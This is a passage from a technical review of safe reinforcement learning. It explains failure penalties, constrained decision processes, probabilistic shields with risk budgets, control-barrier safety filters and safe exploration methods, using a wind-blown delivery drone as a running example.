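The last column is C/(1 − γ), the discounted total of incurring C at every step forever. The penalty is modest for short delays, since an agent that fails also loses all its future rewards, but it becomes very large for long ones. A car that needs ten steps to brake is therefore a much easier case than a drone that runs out of battery 500 steps after passing its last landing place.

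To apply this with a learned model, Thomas and colleagues assume that it predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The agent judges each action by the worst state in the set. If some action's worst-case value is at least r_min/(1 − γ), the agent's choice is guaranteed to be safe. This method combines a penalty for failure with caution about the model, but far from the data the set may have to be so large that no action meets this threshold.

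The practical algorithm uses an ensemble, looks ten steps ahead and updates C from observed rewards. Using the ensemble's worst prediction made the agent too cautious and harmed exploration, so the algorithm averages over the predictions instead, which means the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. On four simulated robots, it achieved returns comparable to those of several model-free safe methods, including a Lagrangian one, with far fewer violations. Some of this advantage may come from the model, which lets the agent practise in simulated runs.

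### Penalties in random environments

When the environment is random, it may be impossible to rule out failure. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a safe policy as one that minimizes the probability of failure from every state. If the safest route has a 1% crash rate, a policy that takes it counts as safe.

They consider tasks without discounting in which every run eventually ends, either safely or in failure. Their penalty depends on two properties of the environment:

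- D is the longest expected time before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it.
- K measures how much the agent's choices matter. For any two different policies, take the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most. K is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies.

The reward for failing must then be lower than

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/K}

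where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. If R_min is at most zero and R_max at least zero, a riskier policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D in ordinary reward over a safer one. There is some state from which its failure probability is higher by at least K, so a penalty of that maximum gain divided by K is enough to cancel the advantage.

Suppose the drone can only choose between the gap and the detour. Its rewards range from −2 for an ordinary move to 98 for the move that completes a delivery. D is 12 and K is 0.0975, so the formula gives a penalty of about 12,300, but any penalty above about 67 would give the detour the higher return. The formula therefore gives a sufficient penalty but not the smallest one, which contradicts Nangue Tasse and colleagues' statement that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe.

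A policy that is safe in this sense can be very conservative. If one route has a crash rate of 2% and returns 90 before any penalty, and another has a crash rate of 1.9% and returns 20, only the second is safe. The optimal policy for a CMDP with a limit of 3% would take the first. Making the penalty larger than necessary is harmless in Massiani's deterministic problems, but here it can reduce the drone's return before penalties by 70 points per flight while lowering the crash rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

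Since D and K are hard to measure, the practical algorithm tracks the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated for any state. It uses the lowest minus the highest as the reward for failing, or the lowest reward seen so far if that is lower. This corresponds to K = 1, which is correct in a deterministic environment where the agent can reach a safe goal. In a stochastic environment, each failure lowers the value estimates and thereby increases the penalty, so the agent has to fail repeatedly before the penalty is large enough.

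Nangue Tasse and colleagues added this penalty to TRPO and compared it with CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on a modified Safety Gym task. Any collision ended the episode, and the two constrained algorithms had a cost limit of zero, the setting that worked best for them. Over ten training runs, the agent with the learned penalty failed much less often than either constrained agent. Its return was lower, partly because the robot also received reward for moving towards the goal, which encouraged risky short cuts. The constrained agents took these short cuts and often collided.

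This test suits a penalty because a collision is final and the aim is to have as few as possible. With a limit of zero, λ cannot fall, since the cost is never below the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian should therefore behave increasingly like an agent with a large penalty, and its poor result may reflect how slowly λ rose. The experiment doesn't test the problem Lagrangian methods were designed for, which is to use up a permitted amount of cost without exceeding it.

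Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues again use the difference between the highest and lowest estimated state values as the penalty in their follow-up paper, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (2026). They point out that the penalty works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune. The 2023 method applies only to failures that end a run and treats them all as equally bad.

### Why the theorems do not cover learning

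These theorems describe the optimal policy for an agent that has the correct value of every action. A penalty changes the agent's behaviour only after the agent has failed and received the penalty, or has a model that predicts the failure. Before that, a penalty of 10,000 gives no more protection than a penalty of 1. This is probably why raising the collision penalty didn't help Kahn's quadrotor.

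Exploration causes further failures. Suppose the drone flies beside a wall and takes a random action one time in ten. One of its four moves leads into the wall, so random actions alone cause a crash on one step in forty, whatever the penalty. A larger penalty can even prolong the exploration that causes these crashes. In a small grid world with lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that large penalties slowed learning, while small ones produced unsafe policies.

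A Lagrangian agent has the same difficulty, because λ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. Wendl and colleagues avoid it by giving their agent a conservative policy to fall back on.

### Limits that no fixed reward reproduces

If a designer permits some failures, a fixed penalty may not produce the best policy. With a failure limit of 5%, the drone should fly through the gap on 51% of its trips. But it always flies through the gap if the penalty for a crash is below 67, because that route then has the higher return, and always takes the detour if the penalty is above 67. When the two routes have equal returns, every mixture of them is optimal, including always flying through the gap.

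Changing the reward in some other way doesn't help. An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices. If a random policy is also optimal, the actions it mixes must have equal value, so the reward gives the agent no reason to mix them in the right proportions.

Massiani and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which an agent can either stay in a safe state or collect a reward of 1 by failing. With γ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on discounted risk, the best policy fails with probability 0.1. Only a penalty of exactly 10 makes this policy optimal, and at that penalty an agent that always fails does equally well. A Lagrangian algorithm can therefore find the correct λ and still end with a policy that exceeds the limit. One solution is to keep the policies from many rounds of training and pick one at random for each run. For the drone, this would give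 a crash rate close to 5%.

The problem affects limits on averages. A budget for each run can be built into the reward if the agent's state includes the remaining budget, as in Sauté RL, although the penalty may need to be very large in a random environment. A ban on failure can be built into the reward without adding to the state, provided that failure is avoidable and happens soon enough once it becomes inevitable.

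For the drone, replacing the 5% limit with a large penalty reduces the expected return from 79.4 to 76 and the crash rate from 5% to zero. A company that wants as few crashes as possible might prefer that result despite the lower return. The constraint is more useful when it limits something like battery wear or noise, which the company accepts up to a certain average and has no reason to reduce further.

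## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield checks each action against a model of what could follow and blocks those that are too dangerous. It can therefore protect a drone as early as its first training flight, which a penalty for crashing cannot do.

To build a shield, engineers need a safety specification and a model of the dynamics that matter for safety. The specification describes forbidden behaviour and is separate from the reward. It can involve time, such as a rule that a delivery drone must arrive within 30 minutes, and engineers then add a clock to the state. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature and the delivery address in the drone example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers can therefore often compute a shield even when the whole task is too large to solve.

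### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. The learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list, as versions of PPO and deep Q-learning can. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe, so it works with any algorithm.

Replacing actions can interfere with learning, though. If the drone chooses east but the shield sends it north, and the algorithm credits the result to east, the drone learns something false about flying east. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the result to the action the drone actually took. Replacements can also slow exploration, and engineers can reduce this slowdown by substituting a similar action or the agent's second choice.

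### An absolute shield as a game

Engineers compute an absolute shield by solving a game in which the agent picks an action and the environment then picks the worst possible outcome. To solve it, they find every dangerous state, meaning one from which the environment can force a failure.

Suppose the wind blows so strongly from the southwest that the drone can only fly north or east, and on any move a gust may carry it diagonally northeast instead. The grid has columns 1 to 5 from west to east and rows A to E from south to north. A building fills cells 5A to 5D, and everything else, including the space outside the grid, is open air. The engineers find the dangerous cells as follows:

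1. Start with the unsafe cells, which are the four building cells.
2. Add every cell from which each of the drone's moves has at least one outcome already in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

The first round adds 4A, 4B and 4C. From 4C, for example, a move east hits the building, and a gust can turn a move north into a crash at 5D. Cell 4D stays out of the set because a move north leads to 4E or 5E, both open. The second round adds 3A and 3B, since every move from them could end in column 4 below row D. The third round adds 2A, and the fourth adds nothing because a move north from 1A leads to 1B or 2B, and neither is dangerous.

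| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| D | safe | safe | safe | safe | building |
| C | safe | safe | safe | round 1 | building |
| B | safe | safe | round 2 | round 1 | building |
| A | safe | round 3 | round 2 | round 1 | building |

The shield allows a move only if all its possible outcomes are safe. In 1A it blocks east, although the building is four columns away. The drone could land in 2A, and three gusts in a row could then carry it through 3B and 4C into the building. Every safe cell has at least one allowed move, so the drone always has a move available. Computation time grows in proportion to the size of the game.

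*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a test in which a drone had to deliver parcels while avoiding buildings and a second drone. The shield was designed as if the second drone were trying to cause a collision. Over five training runs, the shielded agent had no collisions and learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed. The shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone. The unshielded agent eventually earned about the same reward.

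### Limiting the probability of failure

If a gust has a 5% chance on each move, three in a row happen once in 8,000 attempts. The absolute shield blocks the move into 2A regardless of how unlikely this is.

A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if, after it, the least achievable probability of failure within h steps is at most ε. Engineers choose h and ε. "Least achievable" means that the agent does everything it can to stay safe from then on. If x(s, h) is this probability for a state s, then x is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere

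x(s, h) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′, h − 1)

with x(s, 0) = 0. The shield calculates the sum for each action and compares it with ε.

With 5% gusts and a horizon of ten steps, the six dangerous cells turn out to be very different:

| Cell | Least achievable crash probability |
|---|---|
| 2A | 0.0125% |
| 3B | 0.25% |
| 3A | 0.725% |
| 4C | 5% |
| 4B | 9.75% |
| 4A | 14.3% |

At ε = 1%, the shield allows the drone to fly east from 1A and 2A, but not from 3A, 3B or 3C, where that move carries a risk of 4.75% or more. At ε = 5%, it also allows the drone to fly east from 3C.

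In a second test from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone, and the shields looked 20 steps ahead with ε set to 0, 3% or 5%. Lower values of ε led to fewer crashes in training. With ε at 0, the drone flew all the way around a building, which reduced its reward. The two shields that allowed some risk let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. The agent learned faster and earned more reward with these two shields than with no shield or the strictest one.

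A drone can still end up in a state with no allowed action, for instance because the model was wrong. Engineers therefore need to give it a fallback, such as landing, braking or taking the least dangerous action available. If no action is safe enough even at the start, they have to relax the specification.

### When acceptable risks add up

A probabilistic shield of this kind does not guarantee that the whole run stays within ε. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between a safer action A and a riskier action B. Its probability of failure over four steps should be at most 10%, and any policy that takes B at most once meets this limit.

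Suppose A has no risk and B fails 6% of the time. At the first step, the agent could take B and then A three times, for a total risk of 6%, so the shield allows B. If the agent survives, the shield makes the same calculation at the second step and allows B again, because the state doesn't include the risk already taken. An agent that takes B all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.94⁴, or about 22%, even though the shield allowed every action.

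One alternative is to allow B only if the agent has not taken it before. Methods known as permissive policies do this, but they are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, since they count past risks even when nothing went wrong. Another is never to allow B, which works here but in other problems can leave the agent with no allowed action even though a safe policy exists. The review uses the shield that allows B every time, despite its weakness. This shield ensures only that the agent can still meet the limit from its current state onwards.

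### Carrying a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a number q to the state. It is the highest probability of ever failing that the agent may still incur, and it starts at the overall limit p. With each action, the agent also chooses a budget q(s′) for every state it might reach. The shield enforces two rules:

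- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the states, is at most q.
- No state gets a budget below β(s′), an upper bound on the least achievable probability of failing from there.

An unsafe state has β = 1, so its budget must be 100%. For the agent with the 10% limit, taking B therefore requires

0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × q′ ≤ 0.10

which leaves a budget q′ of at most 4.26% if it survives. That is not enough to take B again for certain. But the rules also allow random choices, and the agent can take B with probability 71%, since 0.71 × 6% is about 4.26%. Its total risk is then exactly 10%.

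The average budget cannot rise from one step to the next, and a failed run has a budget of 1. The share of failed runs therefore cannot exceed the average budget, which is at most p. This limit does not depend on how good the policy is, so it holds for every policy the agent tries during training.

The agent can also divide its budget unevenly. If a move leads to open air 95% of the time and to a narrow passage 5% of the time, an agent with a 1% budget can assign 0% to the open air and 20% to the passage, where it may need to take a risk.

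The shield also recovers the policy that no fixed penalty could reliably produce, in which the drone flies through the gap on 51% of its trips. A budget of 5% allows at most this share, and the agent uses the whole budget because doing so increases its reward. More generally, the paper proves that if β is exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies within the limit. If β is slightly too high, the return is close to the best possible as long as some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

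These theorems assume a finite decision process whose safety-relevant probabilities are known. Value iteration, the usual method for calculating β, starts from zero and approaches the true risk from below, so stopping early would understate that risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also gives an upper bound.

The shield was tested with PPO on six small simulated tasks, including a bridge over lava and a version of Pacman. The Pacman shield's model left out the coins, which don't affect safety, but still had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within its limits throughout training and earned much more reward than CPO or PPO-Lagrangian. Those two appeared to learn the limits but did poorly at the tasks, perhaps because they converge slowly when limits are strict. The comparison favours the shield because it had the safety dynamics from the start.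 On the bridge tasks, the shielded agent learned much more slowly than ordinary PPO, which ignored the lava and went straight ahead.

The limit applies to each episode, so training can still involve some failures. The bridge tasks had a limit of 1% and 200,000 training steps, with at most 600 steps per episode, so training lasted at least 333 episodes. An agent with a 1% chance of failure in every episode would fall into the lava at least three times on average.

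A simpler fix is to divide the limit among the steps. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if the risks allowed at the individual steps add up to at most ε, the whole run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof also requires a backup policy that meets the limit from every starting state. But a fixed division can leave some of the allowed risk unused. If the 10% limit were split evenly over four steps, each step would get 2.5%, and the agent could never take B.

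### Budgets without a model, and richer specifications

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the known model with a learned critic, a network that estimates the lowest expected cost achievable after each action. The budget then limits expected cost, as in a constrained decision process, instead of the probability of failure.

When the agent's proposed action has an expected cost above the remaining budget, the shield sometimes takes the action that the critic rates safest instead. For example, suppose the proposed action has an expected cost of 8, the safest action has an expected cost of 2, and the remaining budget is 5. Without discounting, the shield takes each action half the time, so the average cost is 5.

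The guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic's largest error for any state and action is Δ, the expected discounted cost can exceed the starting budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of 2, and an error of 0.1 allows 20. The experiments used cost limits of 5 and 10, so the bound is of little use unless the critic is very accurate. Nobody can check the error of a neural network with continuous inputs for every input. The proof that the shield preserves the best achievable return covers only deterministic environments.

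The method performed better in practice than one might expect from the bound. The tests covered six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs each. The method kept two simulated running robots under their cost limits throughout training. In two tasks that required a robot to circle inside a boundary, it met the limits after a few steps. In the two hardest tasks, which involved driving to a goal around hazards, its average cost was near or below the limit, but some runs exceeded it. Sauté RL was the only other consistently safe method, and it earned almost no reward on those two tasks. On Hopper, however, Sauté RL scored highest.

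Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *SC2*, extend budgets to specifications that contain one probability inside another. For example, an engineer could require at least a 90% probability that the drone never enters a state from which its chance of avoiding a crash forever is below 60%. Below that level, a human might prefer to take over. The state now includes a separate number for each part of the specification. They prove that the agent meets the specification throughout training and that the shield excludes none of the best safe policies. Their four experiments report only rewards, because safety follows from the construction, and include no comparison with other methods. Like the earlier shield for a single probability, this one requires knowing the probabilities of the decision process.

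### Safety filters for continuous control

A robot's positions and speeds are continuous, so its states can't be listed and checked one by one. Control engineers use safety filters, which replace unsafe commands as a post-shield does. These filters keep the robot inside an invariant set, a region it can always stay in given the right commands.

A control barrier function B is positive inside such a region and zero at its edge. In discrete time, the filter might require

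B(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × B(current state)

With α = 0.2, a drone 10 metres from a wall may approach by at most 2 metres in the next step, then 1.6, then 1.28, so it slows down and never reaches the wall. If the agent's command breaks the rule, the filter finds the closest command that satisfies it. A drone moving at 8 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 8 metres to stop, so B must equal the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. Finding a suitable B for a complicated robot can be difficult.

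A predictive filter simulates the proposed command followed by a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill. If the simulated robot reaches a state known to be safe, the filter allows the command. If the filter rejects the next command, the robot can carry out the backup manoeuvre that was already checked.

Reachability-based filters compute the largest possible invariant set in advance, using much the same backward reasoning as in the grid game. A filter with a larger set has to intervene less often.

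### Whether a filter costs reward

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter need not reduce the return that a safe agent can eventually achieve. Engineers often assume that a filter makes the agent worse at its task. This can happen, for example, when an agent unaware of the filter keeps attempting unsafe actions, so that the robot wavers between the agent's commands and the filter's corrections.

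A perfect filter φ turns every proposed action into a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged. "Safe" means that the next state is certain to lie in the largest invariant set. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in that set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. The proof treats the filter as part of the environment:

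1. In any state, the actions that come out of the filter are exactly the safe ones. Each safe action comes out when the agent proposes it, and unsafe actions never do.
2. Choosing the best proposal is therefore equivalent to choosing the best safe action:

   max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE V(s′)] = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γE V(s′)]

3. This equation determines the value of every state, and it has only one solution. The best return with the filter therefore equals the best return of any policy that never fails.

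The filtered environment is an ordinary decision process, so algorithms that converge on such processes also converge here under the usual conditions. Training is safe because no unsafe action reaches the robot. The learning algorithm records the action the agent proposed rather than the one the robot executed. This differs from the advice for post-shields, but by the theorem it does not prevent convergence.

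The theorem compares the filtered agent only with policies that never fail. In the drone example, the filter blocks the gap, so the best return is 76, from the detour. Without the filter, the drone could get 82.5 by using the gap, or 79.4 under a 5% crash limit. A filter that blocks more than necessary can lower the return further. If it also blocked the detour, the drone would make no deliveries.

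The policy is safe only with its filter. During training, proposing an unsafe action has the same consequences as proposing the safe action that replaces it, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one. If engineers removed the filter at deployment, the drone might fly into a wall. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter added only after training.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. The car's observations have 40 or more dimensions, too many to compute an exact reachability filter, so they trained a fallback policy to keep the car safe and a network to predict whether each state was safe. They built two filters from these. The first used the network's predictions. The second simulated each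 proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action if the car could come to a stop. A stationary car is safe in these tasks because nothing else moves.

Over five training runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The filter that relied on the network allowed some, but fewer than occurred with CPO or with an ordinary agent whose episodes ended at each violation. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the other methods' final returns. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned fastest and earned the most reward, probably because it spent no time on crashes.

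The count of zero violations covers only the 100,000 to 150,000 steps in which the car learned its task, not the two million steps used earlier to train the fallback policy. The filter also used a simulator that matched the car exactly, and a real robot would need an equally reliable model. Stopping does not guarantee safety for some robots, such as a drone flying among other aircraft.

### The model and the size of the problem

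A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model, and wrong probabilities can invalidate it just as a missing obstacle can. If the model gives a gust in the gap a 5% chance when the true chance is 10%, a shield with a 10% risk limit will approve the route at an estimated risk of 9.75%, but the drone will crash on 19% of its flights. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) finds that shields built on a single estimate of each probability can violate their safety limits, and uses sets of plausible probabilities instead.

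A shield also needs information about the current state. If it has information about only part of its surroundings, computing exactly which actions are safe can be impossible even in principle, although engineers can sometimes build a stricter shield that allows only some of the safe actions.

The computation time of a probabilistic shield grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. The number of states is the main difficulty because each added feature multiplies it. One drone on a grid of 25 cells has 25 states, two drones have 625, and five have nearly ten million. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best methods handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. The exact method for continuous systems can handle only about six state variables. A quadrotor needs six for its position and velocity, and more for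 its tilt and rotation.

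## Enforcing constraints when the environment is unknown

A shield can protect an agent from its first action onward, but only if engineers already have a model of the dynamics. In an unknown environment, the agent has to learn that model while it acts. In the methods with the strongest guarantees for this situation, designers set an explicit limit, and the agent's epistemic uncertainty determines how far from that limit it has to stay.

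Suppose the drone must not touch a certain wall and, from its records, can estimate only that the strongest gust would push it between 1 and 4 metres. It has to stay at least 4 metres away, because a gust might push it that far. Flights at that distance provide data about the wind near the wall. If the data narrow the range to between 1.5 and 2.5 metres, the drone may fly 2.5 metres from the wall and collect data there. If the true figure is 2 metres and the range always contains it, the drone never flies closer than 2 metres.

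The general procedure is:

1. Begin with a policy that is known to meet the limit.
2. Build the set of models that are consistent with the data.
3. Run a policy that meets the limit under every model in the set.
4. Use the new data to shrink the set, which lets more policies pass, and return to step 3.

The first step is to assume a safe start. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) calls this assumption crucial because ensuring safety without any prior knowledge of the system is unrealistic. Before the first flight, there are no data to rule out the possibility that every manoeuvre ends in a crash.

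The fourth step assumes smoothness. Flights 4 metres from the wall help predict the wind at 2.5 metres only if the wind cannot change abruptly in between. Most of the proofs therefore use a Gaussian process, whose kernel expresses this assumption.

Even then, the permitted region may not grow. A drone that gets high reward on its first safe route has no incentive to fly near the wall, so the method must also make it explore.

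### Testing each policy in sampled worlds

Step 3 requires the agent to find the worst model in an infinite set, which is intractable for most continuous systems. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, replaces the infinite set with a finite sample. Its method, SBSRL, assumes that the state changes according to

next state = f(state, action) + noise

where f is unknown. Each episode lasts T steps, and every policy the agent runs must have an expected total cost of at most d.

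Before learning, the agent draws M random functions from a Gaussian process. Each function describes one possible world. In every episode, the agent then does the following:

1. Clip each sampled function to the current confidence bounds, so that no sample strays outside what the data allow.
2. Find the policy with the highest return under the Gaussian process's average prediction, subject to two conditions. Its expected cost must be at most d − Δ in every sampled world, where Δ is a safety margin. It must also be expected to encounter at least a set amount of epistemic uncertainty along the way.
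3. Run the policy for one episode and update the Gaussian process with the results.

Learning ends when no policy meets both conditions. The agent then drops the requirement to encounter uncertainty and keeps the best policy that meets the cost condition.

The safety proof shows that a finite number of worlds can stand in for an infinite one:

1. If M is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, some sampled function is within a distance ζ of the true one for every state variable, in every state and for every action.
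2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function stays inside the confidence bounds in every episode. Clipping can then only bring a sample closer to the truth.
3. Suppose a model's prediction is wrong by e, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The error changes the expected cost of the remaining steps by at most TCe/σ, where C is the highest possible cost of one step. Over T steps, the total change is at most T²Ce/σ. With n state variables, e is at most ζ√n, so the margin is Δ = ζ√n T²C/σ.
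4. The agent doesn't know which sample is the accurate one, but its policy costs at most d − Δ in all of them. Its true expected cost is therefore at most d − Δ + Δ = d.

The first two conditions hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and the limit then holds in every episode.

Keeping the margin small can require a very accurate sample. Suppose the drone has two state variables, a flight lasts 12 moves, the noise is 0.4 metres and the cost of a step is at most 1. Then Δ is about 509ζ. If the limit is 0.05 and the designers want a margin of only 0.01, one sample has to match the true dynamics everywhere to within 0.02 millimetres.

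The number of samples that guarantees such a match is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − e^(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

B limits how far the true dynamics can depart from the engineers' initial model, using a norm that measures both the size and the roughness of the difference. The term e^(−φ) is the probability that a random function with mean zero stays within ζ of zero everywhere. With B = 2, φ = 5 and δ = 5%, a system with two state variables needs about 3.6 million samples, and one with six needs about 5 × 10¹⁸. The paper acknowledges that this worst-case number can be large but reports that far fewer samples kept the agent safe in practice.

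The safety theorem has three main conditions:

- The noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step and of known size.
- The engineers have an initial model and a kernel, and they know a valid B.
- At least one policy stays below the limit, with some room to spare, under every function within the initial bounds.

The last condition is the strict form of the safe-start assumption. It also ensures that the agent always has a permitted policy to run. Engineers can take the initial model from a simulator or recorded data, but they have to know how wrong it might be.

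### Requiring the agent to explore

An exploration bonus like RAZER's needs a weight, and a badly chosen one can make the agent explore irrelevant places or stop exploring too early. SBSRL instead requires a minimum amount of exploration. If the most rewarding policy already passes through enough unfamiliar states, this requirement has no effect. Otherwise, the agent has to choose a more informative policy from those that meet the cost limit.

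Exploration stops once every permitted policy falls below the minimum, because the model then predicts the return and cost of those policies accurately enough. A second theorem shows that this happens after a finite number of episodes, and that the final policy's return is within ε of the best that the agent could safely reach. Halving ε roughly quadruples the bound on the number of episodes. The theorem also assumes that the initial model and the kernel are smooth, and that there is a limit on how fast new data can keep adding information. Common kernels satisfy these conditions.

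The condition "could safely reach" excludes some good policies. The comparison covers only policies connected to a safe starting policy by a continuous path of safe policies. Suppose the drone starts with a policy that passes a tower on the left, and a better route passes it on the right. The policies in between may all send the drone into the tower. The drone might then never find the better route, and the theorem would still hold.

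### Results in simulation and on a race car

The researchers first tested SBSRL with Gaussian processes on two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. The first task limited the pendulum's rotation speed, and the second limited the cart's distance from the centre. Over five training runs per task, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible return. A version that checked the limit only under the average prediction exceeded it in both tasks. Both versions had the same limit, so the comparison is good evidence that accounting for uncertainty kept SBSRL within it.

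They then used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres. The controller sent 60 commands per second. Because measurements were delayed, its input also included recent observations and commands, for a total of 45 numbers. An input that large is difficult for a Gaussian process, so the researchers used an ensemble of five neural networks and required the policy to meet the cost limit under each network. The cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact with the tyres.

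Over three runs of 75 episodes, the car improved on its initial policy and kept its measured cost within the limit. A version that averaged the five cost estimates had higher costs during training. But this test cannot rule out rare accidents, because an agent with a 1% chance of a serious collision per episode would complete all 225 episodes without one about 10% of the time.

The ensemble version also stayed within its limits on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. The researchers trained five initial models per task and continued training five times from each, which shows that the result did not depend on one favorable initial model. On the cart and pole, five networks were enough. Adding more kept the agent further from the limit but slightly reduced its performance.

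### Exploring before earning

ActSafe, an agent developed by As and colleagues, solves the exploration problem by separating it from the task. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores reward and runs the safe policy that is expected to encounter the most uncertainty. It then maximises reward within the enlarged safe set.

The theoretical version starts with a set of policies known to be safe. It adds a new policy if a policy already in the set is similar enough, that is, if

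(worst-case cost of the old policy) + (largest change in cost from switching to the new one) ≤ d

The worst case covers all models consistent with the data, so more new policies pass as these models converge. To bound the change in cost, the engineers have to know how quickly the dynamics and the cost can vary.

For the drone, suppose that changing a command by 1 metre changes the next position by at most 1 metre and the cost by at most 1. If the new policy's commands differ from the old policy's by *a* metres at every step, they raise the expected cost of a 12-move flight with 0.4 metres of noise by at most 372*a*. If the old policy's worst-case cost is 0.01 and the limit is 0.05, the commands may differ by only a tenth of a millimetre. The agent can repeat this step, but changing a command by a metre at that rate would take thousands of repetitions.

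As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode meets the expected-cost limit and the final policy is close to the best in the reachable set. The number of episodes the proof requires grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

The practical version of ActSafe searches for a policy that meets the limit under every plausible model, rather than comparing policies with one another. With Gaussian processes on the pendulum and the cart, it incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration, while two versions without pessimism both incurred some. ActSafe's final return was lower than that of either version. In the later comparison with SBSRL on the pendulum, ActSafe learned more slowly because it spent its first three or five episodes only exploring.

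On Safety Gym tasks with camera images, ActSafe broke the limit much less than earlier methods but again earned less reward. It also solved tasks that rewarded the robot only at the goal, while an agent that pursued reward from the start did much worse on them.

### Falling back on a trusted policy

SBSRL and ActSafe determine whether a policy is safe before each episode begins, while SOOPER (Wendl et al.) checks each action during the episode. SOOPER's conservative fallback policy must stay within the cost limit under every initially plausible model. Its expected cost in every state must also be no higher than that of the best policy for the constrained task.

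Before each action, the agent adds up two quantities:

- the cost incurred so far
- a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes this action and then follows the conservative policy.

If the sum is below d, the agent takes its own action. Otherwise, it follows the conservative policy. Suppose the budget is 5 and the drone has already used 2. It may take an action with an estimated future cost of 2.5, but not one with an estimated future cost of 3.2. (Both figures include the discount.)

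The pessimistic estimate uses an uncertainty penalty, much as MOPO does, but adds it to the cost instead of subtracting it from the reward. This avoids a search for the worst model. The penalty weight in the proof is

λ = Cγ(1 + √n)β / ((1 − γ)σ)

where β is the width of the confidence bounds in standard deviations. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, two state variables, β = 2 and σ = 0.4 metres, λ is about 1,195. One millimetre of epistemic uncertainty then adds about 1.2 to the estimated cost of a step whose real cost cannot exceed 1.

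The agent improves its own policy in simulated runs that end wherever the check would fail. It then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the conservative policy would obtain from that point. It therefore learns to avoid needing the conservative policy when it can safely obtain more reward without it. A bonus for uncertainty encourages it to gather data that reduce the need for the conservative policy.

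Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also bound the total reward lost during learning, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. ActSafe has no such bound on lost reward, because it may collect almost no reward while it explores.

The SOOPER experiments used different dynamics from those on which the conservative policy had been trained. SOOPER met the limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks, and no other method that met it performed clearly better. In five runs on a real race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the conservative policy's reward without breaking the limit.

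A shield for an unknown system can use the same idea by allowing an action only if a recovery policy could return the system to safety from every next state within a Gaussian process's bounds. Conformal prediction could supply the bounds instead, but only while new data resemble the calibration data.

### Stopping when no action is certain to be safe

The three methods so far limit expected cost. MASE, the method of Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, sets a stricter limit that applies at every step. The agent estimates the cost of each action and permits the action only if

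estimated cost + uncertainty ≤ current threshold

With a threshold of 0.35, an action with an estimated cost of 0.2 passes if the uncertainty is 0.1 but not if it is 0.2.

This check looks only one step ahead, so the agent can end up in a state where no action passes. Wachi and colleagues deal with this by assuming an emergency stop that always returns the agent to its starting state. If the uncertainty bounds on the cost are also valid, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent breaks no limit at any step of training. It doesn't need a model of the dynamics, because the emergency stop can return it from states that would otherwise be irrecoverable. Wendl and colleagues call the emergency stop a restrictive assumption, since it amounts to being able to stop time in any state.

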